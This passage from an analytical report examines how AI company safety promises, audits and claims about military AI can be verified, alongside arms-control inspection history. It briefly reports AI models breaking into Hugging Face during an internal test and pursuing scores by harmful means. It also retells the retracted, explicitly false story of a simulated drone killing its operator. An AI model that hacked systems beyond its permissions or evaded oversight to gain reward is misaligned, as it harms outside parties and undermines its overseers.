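| Promise | Highly capable systems will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Anthropic will test models for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute" |
| What would break it | Safeguards that somebody judges insufficient | A fivefold jump without a test |
| Evidence needed | An argument about how much risk is acceptable | Training records and the dates of the tests |

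Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The adjustment is somewhat debatable, but the promise is precise enough that people can tell when it has been broken, unlike a promise to sufficiently minimize a risk. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late.

A company may word a promise vaguely in good faith, because it can't list in advance every safeguard that a future model will need. Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise promise. For example, the public learned of the three-day delay only because Anthropic disclosed it.

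### Comparing the promise with the public record

The easiest check can be done with only a web browser. The investigator finds the version of the company's safety framework that was in force at the time, identifies what should have triggered the promised action, and looks for that action in the company's own publications, such as the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. The version matters because companies can change their frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

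Google published no safety report when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In July 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the best models of the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also promised to be publicly transparent about how it assessed risks, with exceptions for sensitive information.

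Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also told *Time* that the institute had received the model only after the release.

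No one disputes the dates, so the case depends on what the promises meant. Google's claim that an experimental version didn't count is weak, because within days anyone could use the model for free, and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent model. Google clearly defeated the purpose of reporting, which is to let people judge a model when they start using it. But it is harder to show that Google broke the promises as written, because neither set a deadline for the report. No authority ruled on the complaint, since neither promise had the force of law.

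California's SB 53 has since closed most of this gap. It requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. But the law does not count a release as a deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could try the "experimental" argument again.

The second case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking the framework would also have broken the law.

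OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. It also told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Outsiders can't tell from documents how autonomous the model is. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and the public can't examine the experts' reasoning. California's attorney general could demand that reasoning, but the office would neither confirm nor deny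 an investigation and appears not to have announced a finding since.

Five months later, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from an internal test. The intrusion shows that the disputed safeguards address a real danger, but it is not evidence that the February release violated the framework.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with access to private information could check more. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to sources such as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves.

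| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some private information, but largely what the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages risk | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
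| 3 | Few untested assumptions, with all relevant systems and processes in scope | The same, with much greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough independent evidence to expose a company that is trying to deceive | That no significant deception has taken place | Not yet feasible |

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a level 1 auditor could have tested the model's autonomy further. A level 2 auditor might also have read the internal experts' assessment, interviewed them, and checked how OpenAI's staff were using the model. That would probably have been enough to decide whether OpenAI's explanation was reasonable.

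Neither auditor could have ruled out determined deception, because a company that hid a server or altered its records might still pass an audit at the levels now feasible. This weakness matters more for a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat than for a company that wants to reassure its customers.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its model or the software around it. They recommend listing the conditions under which each finding holds and having the finding expire automatically when those conditions change.

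### The accord and the bill

Two American schemes would bring in outside auditors. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

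The other scheme is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would create two kinds of outside check. Compliance auditors would establish whether a company followed its own framework. Independent verification organisations, licensed by the Department of Commerce, would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, stresses this distinction, which matters because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

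| | Accord's auditors | Bill's compliance auditors | Bill's licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The company | The company | The company, from those with a federal licence |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | The company, but never according to the result | Presumably the company; regulations would set funding and conflict rules |
| How often do they report? | No set date | Every year | At least every six months |
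| Who sees the findings? | A committee of the company's board; no stated duty to publish | The public, in a redacted version within 30 days | The government and the company at the same time; the public, in a redacted version within 30 days |
| What follows a bad finding? | The board committee is supposed to ensure a fix | Possible fines of up to $1 million a day for departing from the framework | The company must respond within 14 days, and the verifier then judges its response |

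The bill's arrangements are much stronger. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone down a report before officials saw it. Officials could read the unredacted version and challenge excessive redactions. If a verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill would also cover models that a company uses only internally, like some of those behind the 2026 incidents.

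The bill's weakest point is the standard that verifiers would apply. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed it. Nobody knows how to measure the risk or the benefits precisely, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The bill's verification section would fine companies for withholding records or misrepresenting their response, but not simply for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

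The accord is further along. On 3 December, the administration announced dates for the accord's promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

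Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor if it names the firm, but they will have more trouble judging whether the audit is credible. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An AI company could hire the same firm that designed its controls, or give an auditor such a narrow task that a favourable report was almost certain. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

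Breaking the accord also carries no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

The bill may never become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees, with no later action as of September. Duball described Congress as at an impasse at the end of that month, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. Like the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill has until 3 January 2027 to pass. Of the three kinds of auditors, only the accord's are likely to begin work for now.

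### Who should pay the auditor?

Both schemes rely on private auditors. This makes sense because AI changes faster than legislators can write technical rules, and most of the people who can test it work for private organisations. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that groups such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity and auditing firms, already have much of the necessary expertise, and that legislation could create a market for it. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach and wants verifiers to compete by improving their methods.

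But verifiers can also compete by being lenient, since the company under review chooses among them. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's approval of the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep its client happy.

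One scandal doesn't show how common the problem is, and research on ordinary audits has produced mixed results. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at American companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found in the same year that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Auditors also have reasons to stay independent, since they have reputations to protect and investors can sue them. The choice of auditor may matter more than the fee. In a study of British companies published in 2000, Lennox estimated that companies got more favourable opinions by choosing whether to keep or replace their auditors.

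The clearest experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some of 473 factories for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

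Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI audits also require more judgement than measuring smoke, which makes repeat measurements harder but gives an auditor who favours the company more room to be lenient.

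The FRONTIER Act adopts only some of these ideas. Compliance auditors and their clients could not have a financial stake in each other, and a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report the problems they find. But AI companies would still select and presumably pay their verifiers.

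The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Verifiers might refuse the work without some protection, because a single AI disaster could bankrupt them. But this much protection would leave the fear of losing their licence as almost the only thing keeping them honest. The Department of Commerce could remove more of the conflict of interest, at little extra cost, by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a fee on the industry.

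Somebody would still have to check the auditors' work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections and 39% in 2024. The board picks riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct, but these rates are high for a mature profession with detailed standards. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

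The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill. Sharing secrets with more people increases the risk of a leak, but the bill would let companies limit copying and note-taking and require compliance auditors to work on company premises.

### A clean audit before an incident

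If an auditor approves a company's controls in March and one of the company's AI agents breaks into a hospital's computers in June, the company will probably cite the audit in its defence. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves put malicious software on its tills and stole some 40 million card numbers, and the certificate did not help anyone find out how they got in.

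An audit covers a sample of controls over a limited period. It may miss failures outside its scope, and the company may have changed its model since the audit. A design may also look sound even though the systems don't follow it. An auditor who read only the instructions for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests could have approved a plan that kept Claude offline. To discover that the machines were online, the auditor would have had to check their connections.

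A clean audit should do little to reduce suspicion of a company after an incident, as an example of combining clues shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's controls are seriously weak, or odds of 3 to 7, and that an auditor always passes sound controls but misses serious weaknesses 30% of the time. A clean report lowers the odds of weak controls to 0.9 to 7, a probability of about 11%. If an incident then happens that is ten times as likely with weak controls as with sound ones, the odds rise to 9 to 7. That is a probability of about 56%, compared with 30% before the audit.

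Even that figure covers only the controls. Investigators have to learn from logs and transcripts which agent was involved, who operated it and what it took. Old audit papers can help by showing which systems existed and which logs the company was supposed to keep. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a new assessment after a serious incident, but unless it also asked for a reconstruction of events, the verifier might report only on whether the company was safe at the time of the new assessment.

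## Wreckage, footage and testimony about AI weapons

Armed forces rarely let outside auditors examine their weapons, so investigators usually rely on wreckage, video and participants' accounts to check claims about AI in war. This evidence can often show what kind of weapon hit a building and which side fired it, but it seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the building, because the damage looks the same either way.

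No instrument can detect after an attack whether a person or an AI system selected the target. With other weapons, inspectors can sometimes tell similar types apart by physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads. Chemical weapons investigators can likewise test soil for a nerve agent.

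| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The model, the maker and perhaps the supply route | Whether anyone had switched on its autonomous functions |
| Onboard memory | Settings, software version and commands received | Often everything, if the explosion destroyed it or only the maker can read it |
| Video | The type of weapon, the time and the place | Who chose the target |
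| Radio signals | Whether a link to an operator was active | What the operator did with it |
| Sales literature | What the maker wants buyers to believe | Whether the function works, and whether anyone used it |
| Operators' statements | Orders, procedures and the time spent on checks | Anything the witness did not see or has reason to hide |

The absence of a radio control signal can easily be misread as a sign that software chose the target. Many drones let a person pick a target on a screen and then steer themselves for the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the link. Others receive commands through an optical fibre and need no radio. Suppose investigators would find no control signal in 95% of attacks where software chose the target and in 60% of those where a person did. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.6, so finding no signal would be weak evidence that software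 made the choice.

An unexploded drone with readable memory would be much better evidence, but investigators would still have to determine whether its software found a target itself or only followed one it was given.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In 2021 it became famous as perhaps the first autonomous weapon to hunt people.

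The claim comes from the final report that UN experts sent to the Security Council with their *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). They described an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces backing the UN-recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. In a paragraph reprinted in Rešlová's legal case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the experts wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. They added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

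The "or" leaves unclear which weapons attacked the troops. The statement about connectivity describes how the drones were programmed. It does not establish that any drone attacked with the link off, or that software chose a person as the target. The panel also didn't explicitly report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Verge reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's text those words seem to refer to the forces' Pantsir anti-aircraft systems.

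One of the panel's main jobs was to monitor an arms embargo. For that job, who had sent the drone to Libya mattered much more than who or what had aimed it.

Much of the press was fairly careful. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) expressed doubt in its headline, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) described what the incident would mean "if confirmed". A news story in the AI Incident Database noted that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths from autonomous weapons. Campaigners were less careful. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* stated that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons, and shortened the key sentence, leaving out the ordinary unmanned aircraft.

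The maker, STM, had advertised in a brochure that the drone's machine-learning software could deal with moving targets, including people. After the story spread, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had a commercial reason to promote the capability in the brochure, and later had its reputation as a reason to play it down. The two statements could both be true, since a drone can recognise a person and wait for permission to attack.

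Kallenborn, an analyst who followed the case, thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning was involved. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's reading is better. Kallenborn himself conceded that a Kargu-2 would look the same whether or not it was operating autonomously. McDonald also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to link any death to one weapon. The claim remains unproved because nobody has published a drone's settings, an operator's account or any other record of how a particular attack began.

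### A test that never took place

A more dramatic story was discredited within days. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's online summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could veto its attacks. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's commands.

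News sites found the summary and spread the story around the world on 1 and 2 June. Even the headlines that made clear the death was simulated reported that the test had taken place. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know the outcome was plausible.

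The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, and Hamilton may have felt pressure to withdraw it. But nobody has produced a date, a simulator, a project name or a second participant, all of which a real test would have had. The many articles added no support because they all relied on the same summary of one talk. A reporter could probably have prevented the story by asking Hamilton which software ran the test.

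The retracted story was false, but the danger it illustrated is real. Models have since pursued scores by harmful means in real tests, including the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience with AI targeting. They said Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. According to one source, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm the person was male.

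The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database that helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to check independently that each target met the rules.

The two sides agree that a system existed, that it brought together intelligence about suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about whether the software predicted who belonged to an armed group and how meaningful the human review was. A lecture given before the war makes it harder to believe the army's denial that the software made such predictions. In February 2023, the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit said at Tel Aviv University that it had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from their similarity to known ones.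 He also said that people made the decisions. But he was describing operations in 2021, so the lecture does not prove how Lavender worked in 2023.

The six accounts are firsthand, though readers can't tell how far they overlap. The Guardian published them the same day, but it had received them from Abraham, so its story was not a separate confirmation.

No outsider has checked the figures. The sources said that the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90% correct. If that rate applied to all 37,000, the software would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 2,500 and 5,000. The meaning of "correct" is a larger source of uncertainty, because the army's analysts used the same kind of intelligence as the software to decide who counted as a militant.

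No one outside the army can say how many people died because Lavender marked them. Investigators in Gaza can identify the dead and the bombs, but they would need the targeting file to learn why the army attacked a particular house.

### The school in Minab

The most serious dispute of 2026 concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Missiles destroyed it on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths from public sources, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A UN mission published the same totals, but the match may mean the two shared sources.

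The evidence that the United States hit the school is very strong, even without wreckage. CNN called its early assessment inconclusive because Iran's internet blackout kept it from examining any weapon fragments. A video later showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and The New York Times noted that only the United States was using Tomahawks in the war. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, with the school among the buildings hit. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, but offered no evidence.

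Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible for the strike. In September, the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

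AI's role is much less certain. The US military used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. The system included Anthropic's Claude, which, according to The New York Times, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The US used AI to help choose targets in Iran | Public statements by senior officials | Established |
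| Maven recommended the school site | People involved in the Pentagon's review, speaking to Bloomberg | Plausible, but no records are public |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same group of people | Still testimony |
| The strike would not have happened without AI | No direct evidence | Unproved |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) documents the first claim and treats AI's role at the school as unclear. Bloomberg's findings, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), support the next two claims. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

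The underlying mistake, an outdated record, predated the war. The school building had once been part of the naval base, but The New York Times found that a fence separated the two by 2016. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool not connected to the official target database. The note therefore never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Maven could have recommended the site because the military's records still listed it as a base.

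This fits officials' statements to The New York Times that investigators had considered AI as a cause and thought human error more likely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That is possible, but the military did have AI, and nobody appears to have used it for these checks.

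The best argument for blaming AI concerns speed. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this average does not measure how long they spent checking each one. Still, if software let commanders attack far more places than their staff could check, it could have contributed to the disaster without misidentifying anything. The counterargument is that a supposed naval base would have been an obvious target on the first day of any campaign.

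Some testimony suggests that the software was not at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, officials overrode a correct warning from the software. CNN's sources and Bloomberg's may have been describing different programs, so both accounts could be right.

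Headlines have obscured these distinctions. Erfan (2026) is titled *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article lists overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI. The "not AI" in Albergotti's headline is also too strong, because his sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and some knew only parts of the campaign.

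### Would a decision log have settled these cases?

One proposed remedy is for a force to record how it selects and approves each target, and to let investigators open the record after an alleged violation. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control suggested keeping such evidence secret but depositing a hash of it with a treaty organisation.

Chaining the hashes makes tampering evident. If rᵢ is record number i and H is the function that computes a hash, then

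hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each hash depends on the record and the hash before it, so changing an old record changes every later hash. An army could deposit the latest hash each day without revealing secrets.

| Case | What a complete log could show | Would it settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 | The drone's mode and the operator's last command | Probably, if the record survived outside the drone |
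| Simulated drone | Whether any such test appears among the recorded runs | Only if the list of runs was complete; asking Hamilton was easier |
| Lavender | Scores, and the time between opening and approving each file | Much of it, but not whether each person was a militant |
| Minab | The age of the data, Maven's recommendation, and who dismissed any warning | Most of it, though not what would have happened without AI |

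The Kargu-2 would be the hardest weapon to log. A drone that attacks without a data link can't transmit its log, and the explosion usually destroys the copy on board. The launch station would have to save the settings beforehand, including whether the drone was allowed to choose its own target. Even then, the saved record might not show what the drone attacked.

A log can also record an action without showing whether anyone thought about it. If an officer approved a Lavender target after 20 seconds, the timestamps would confirm how short the review was. But an officer who left the file open for ten minutes without reading it would appear more careful than one who read it quickly. Investigators would have to check which documents the officer opened and also question the officer.

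The hashes protect only what is in the log. They would not expose a false entry made at the time or a strike planned on an unlogged computer. Investigators could look for omissions by comparing the log with known attacks, and treat a missing entry as evidence against the army. That would work better for a large missile strike than for a small drone attack that nobody filmed.

For Minab, the US military probably already has many of the necessary records, and its investigators have examined them. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, they submitted their findings in April to the military command responsible for the war. A tamper-evident log would make the records harder to change, but the public still couldn't see them unless someone with the power to open the log did so. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon to say by 26 October when it would release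 the findings. A month after that deadline, the findings were still secret.

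## What arms-control verification has found and missed

A government that keeps its targeting records secret may still agree by treaty to open other records and even its bases to a rival. Nuclear, missile and chemical-weapons treaties have produced decades of evidence about how well this works.

### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors treat the material much as auditors treat cash. For each plant and period they calculate

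material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors weigh and sample some of the nuclear material themselves, and use seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything on the next visit. They also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because a few particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work.

In a large plant, a small percentage error in the material balance can be a large amount of plutonium. A 1% measurement error at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year comes to 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA uses as its estimate for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also have to watch how the plant operates.

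Measurements like these mainly test whether a declaration is correct. It is harder to test whether the declaration is complete, because undeclared material does not appear in the accounts. But an incorrect detail can reveal an omission. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared, though the samples could not show how much. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two further sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty.

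### Iraq before and after 1991

In 1990, a British minister told parliament that the IAEA had announced on 27 November that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards in Iraq (Hansard, 1990). A year later, the same minister explained that Iraq had evaded the system, although inspections of declared sites had found no significant diversion (Hansard, 1991).

The two statements are compatible because Iraq had done much of its weapons work with undeclared material and in undeclared buildings. Some of those buildings were at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA later argued that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work there if inspectors had had the powers they gained in 1997.

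After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. One inspector, quoted in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, called these "dream conditions for verification". In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA team, describes how Iraq still lied. Its first declaration ran to a few paragraphs and listed only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks, inspectors found tonnes of undeclared material.

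Inspectors in Iraq had nearly unlimited access, but they still needed captured papers and a defector to uncover the country's weapons programme. In September 1991, they raided two office buildings before dawn and refused to give back the documents they found, which led to a stand-off of several days in a car park. The documents included two progress reports on the programme. Iraq denied having such a programme until mid-October, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It released much more information after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the programme's former military leader, fled to Jordan.

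The inspectors also made mistakes. Kelley reports that samples contaminated at the IAEA led to false accusations against Iraq. The teams feared that the inspections would soon end, so they destroyed buildings and equipment before they had finished studying them, and lost evidence of how far Iraq had got.

By early 2003, the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded anyway. Even good verification has little effect if governments have already decided what to do.

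The main lesson from arms control applies well to AI, where an inspector can check every training run on a company's list and learn little about a run that is not on it. A company can also leave something out by mistake, as when Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts.

In 1997 the IAEA's members responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. In 2024, 137 states with full safeguards agreements had one in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 states it could conclude this only about the declared material. Confirming that a state has declared everything takes years, even when the state cooperates.

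Even a good inventory soon goes out of date when inspectors lose access. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and it has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The IAEA can no longer say how much there is or where it is. Iran says the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections impossible.

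Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### South Africa's missing history

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, took them apart, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them. The treaty did not require it to describe its past, but it did have to declare all its nuclear material. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how a team tested whether it had done so. South Africa had kept many plant records since the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require only five years. The team compared them with electricity use, transfers between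 plants and its own measurements. For the two enrichment plants, it also checked that

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium

The team found apparent gaps at both plants, which could mean that somebody had hidden weapons material. Poor measurement could also explain them, because South Africa had paid little attention to depleted uranium, which was worth little. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the uranium-235 content amounts to 20 kg, close to the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

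The team reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The team still appears to have been right about the material, because South Africa had melted down the weapons' uranium and returned it to the declared stock before safeguards began.

A visit to an air force range in the Kalahari desert was less successful. The team saw a metal building, which its hosts described as a store and workshop, took samples, and found no evidence of nuclear tests there. None had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the range in the 1970s for testing nuclear devices, and the 1992 report does not mention them.

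After South Africa disclosed its weapons programme, inspectors could ask better questions. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes an audit showing that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to the programme had been returned. Inspectors matched numbers on surviving weapon parts to the logbooks, and further study of operating records greatly reduced the accounting gap at the plant that had made the weapons material. But the government had finished destroying most of the weapons documents the day before de Klerk's speech, so some of the history rests on interviews.

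The IAEA did not give South Africa full clearance until 2010. Kelley adds that the agency lost its files on the daily work in South Africa and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

An AI developer's old training logs and electricity bills could similarly help inspectors reconstruct what it had trained, if it kept them. But South Africa wanted to be believed, and a state with something to hide would have had good reason to get rid of its records.

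### Missiles and warheads

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection, and posted inspectors outside one missile plant in each country. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It later said that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and displayed the missile's launch canister, but the canister could not show how far the missile flew. NATO governments accepted the American account, but it rested on intelligence that the public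 could not examine. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

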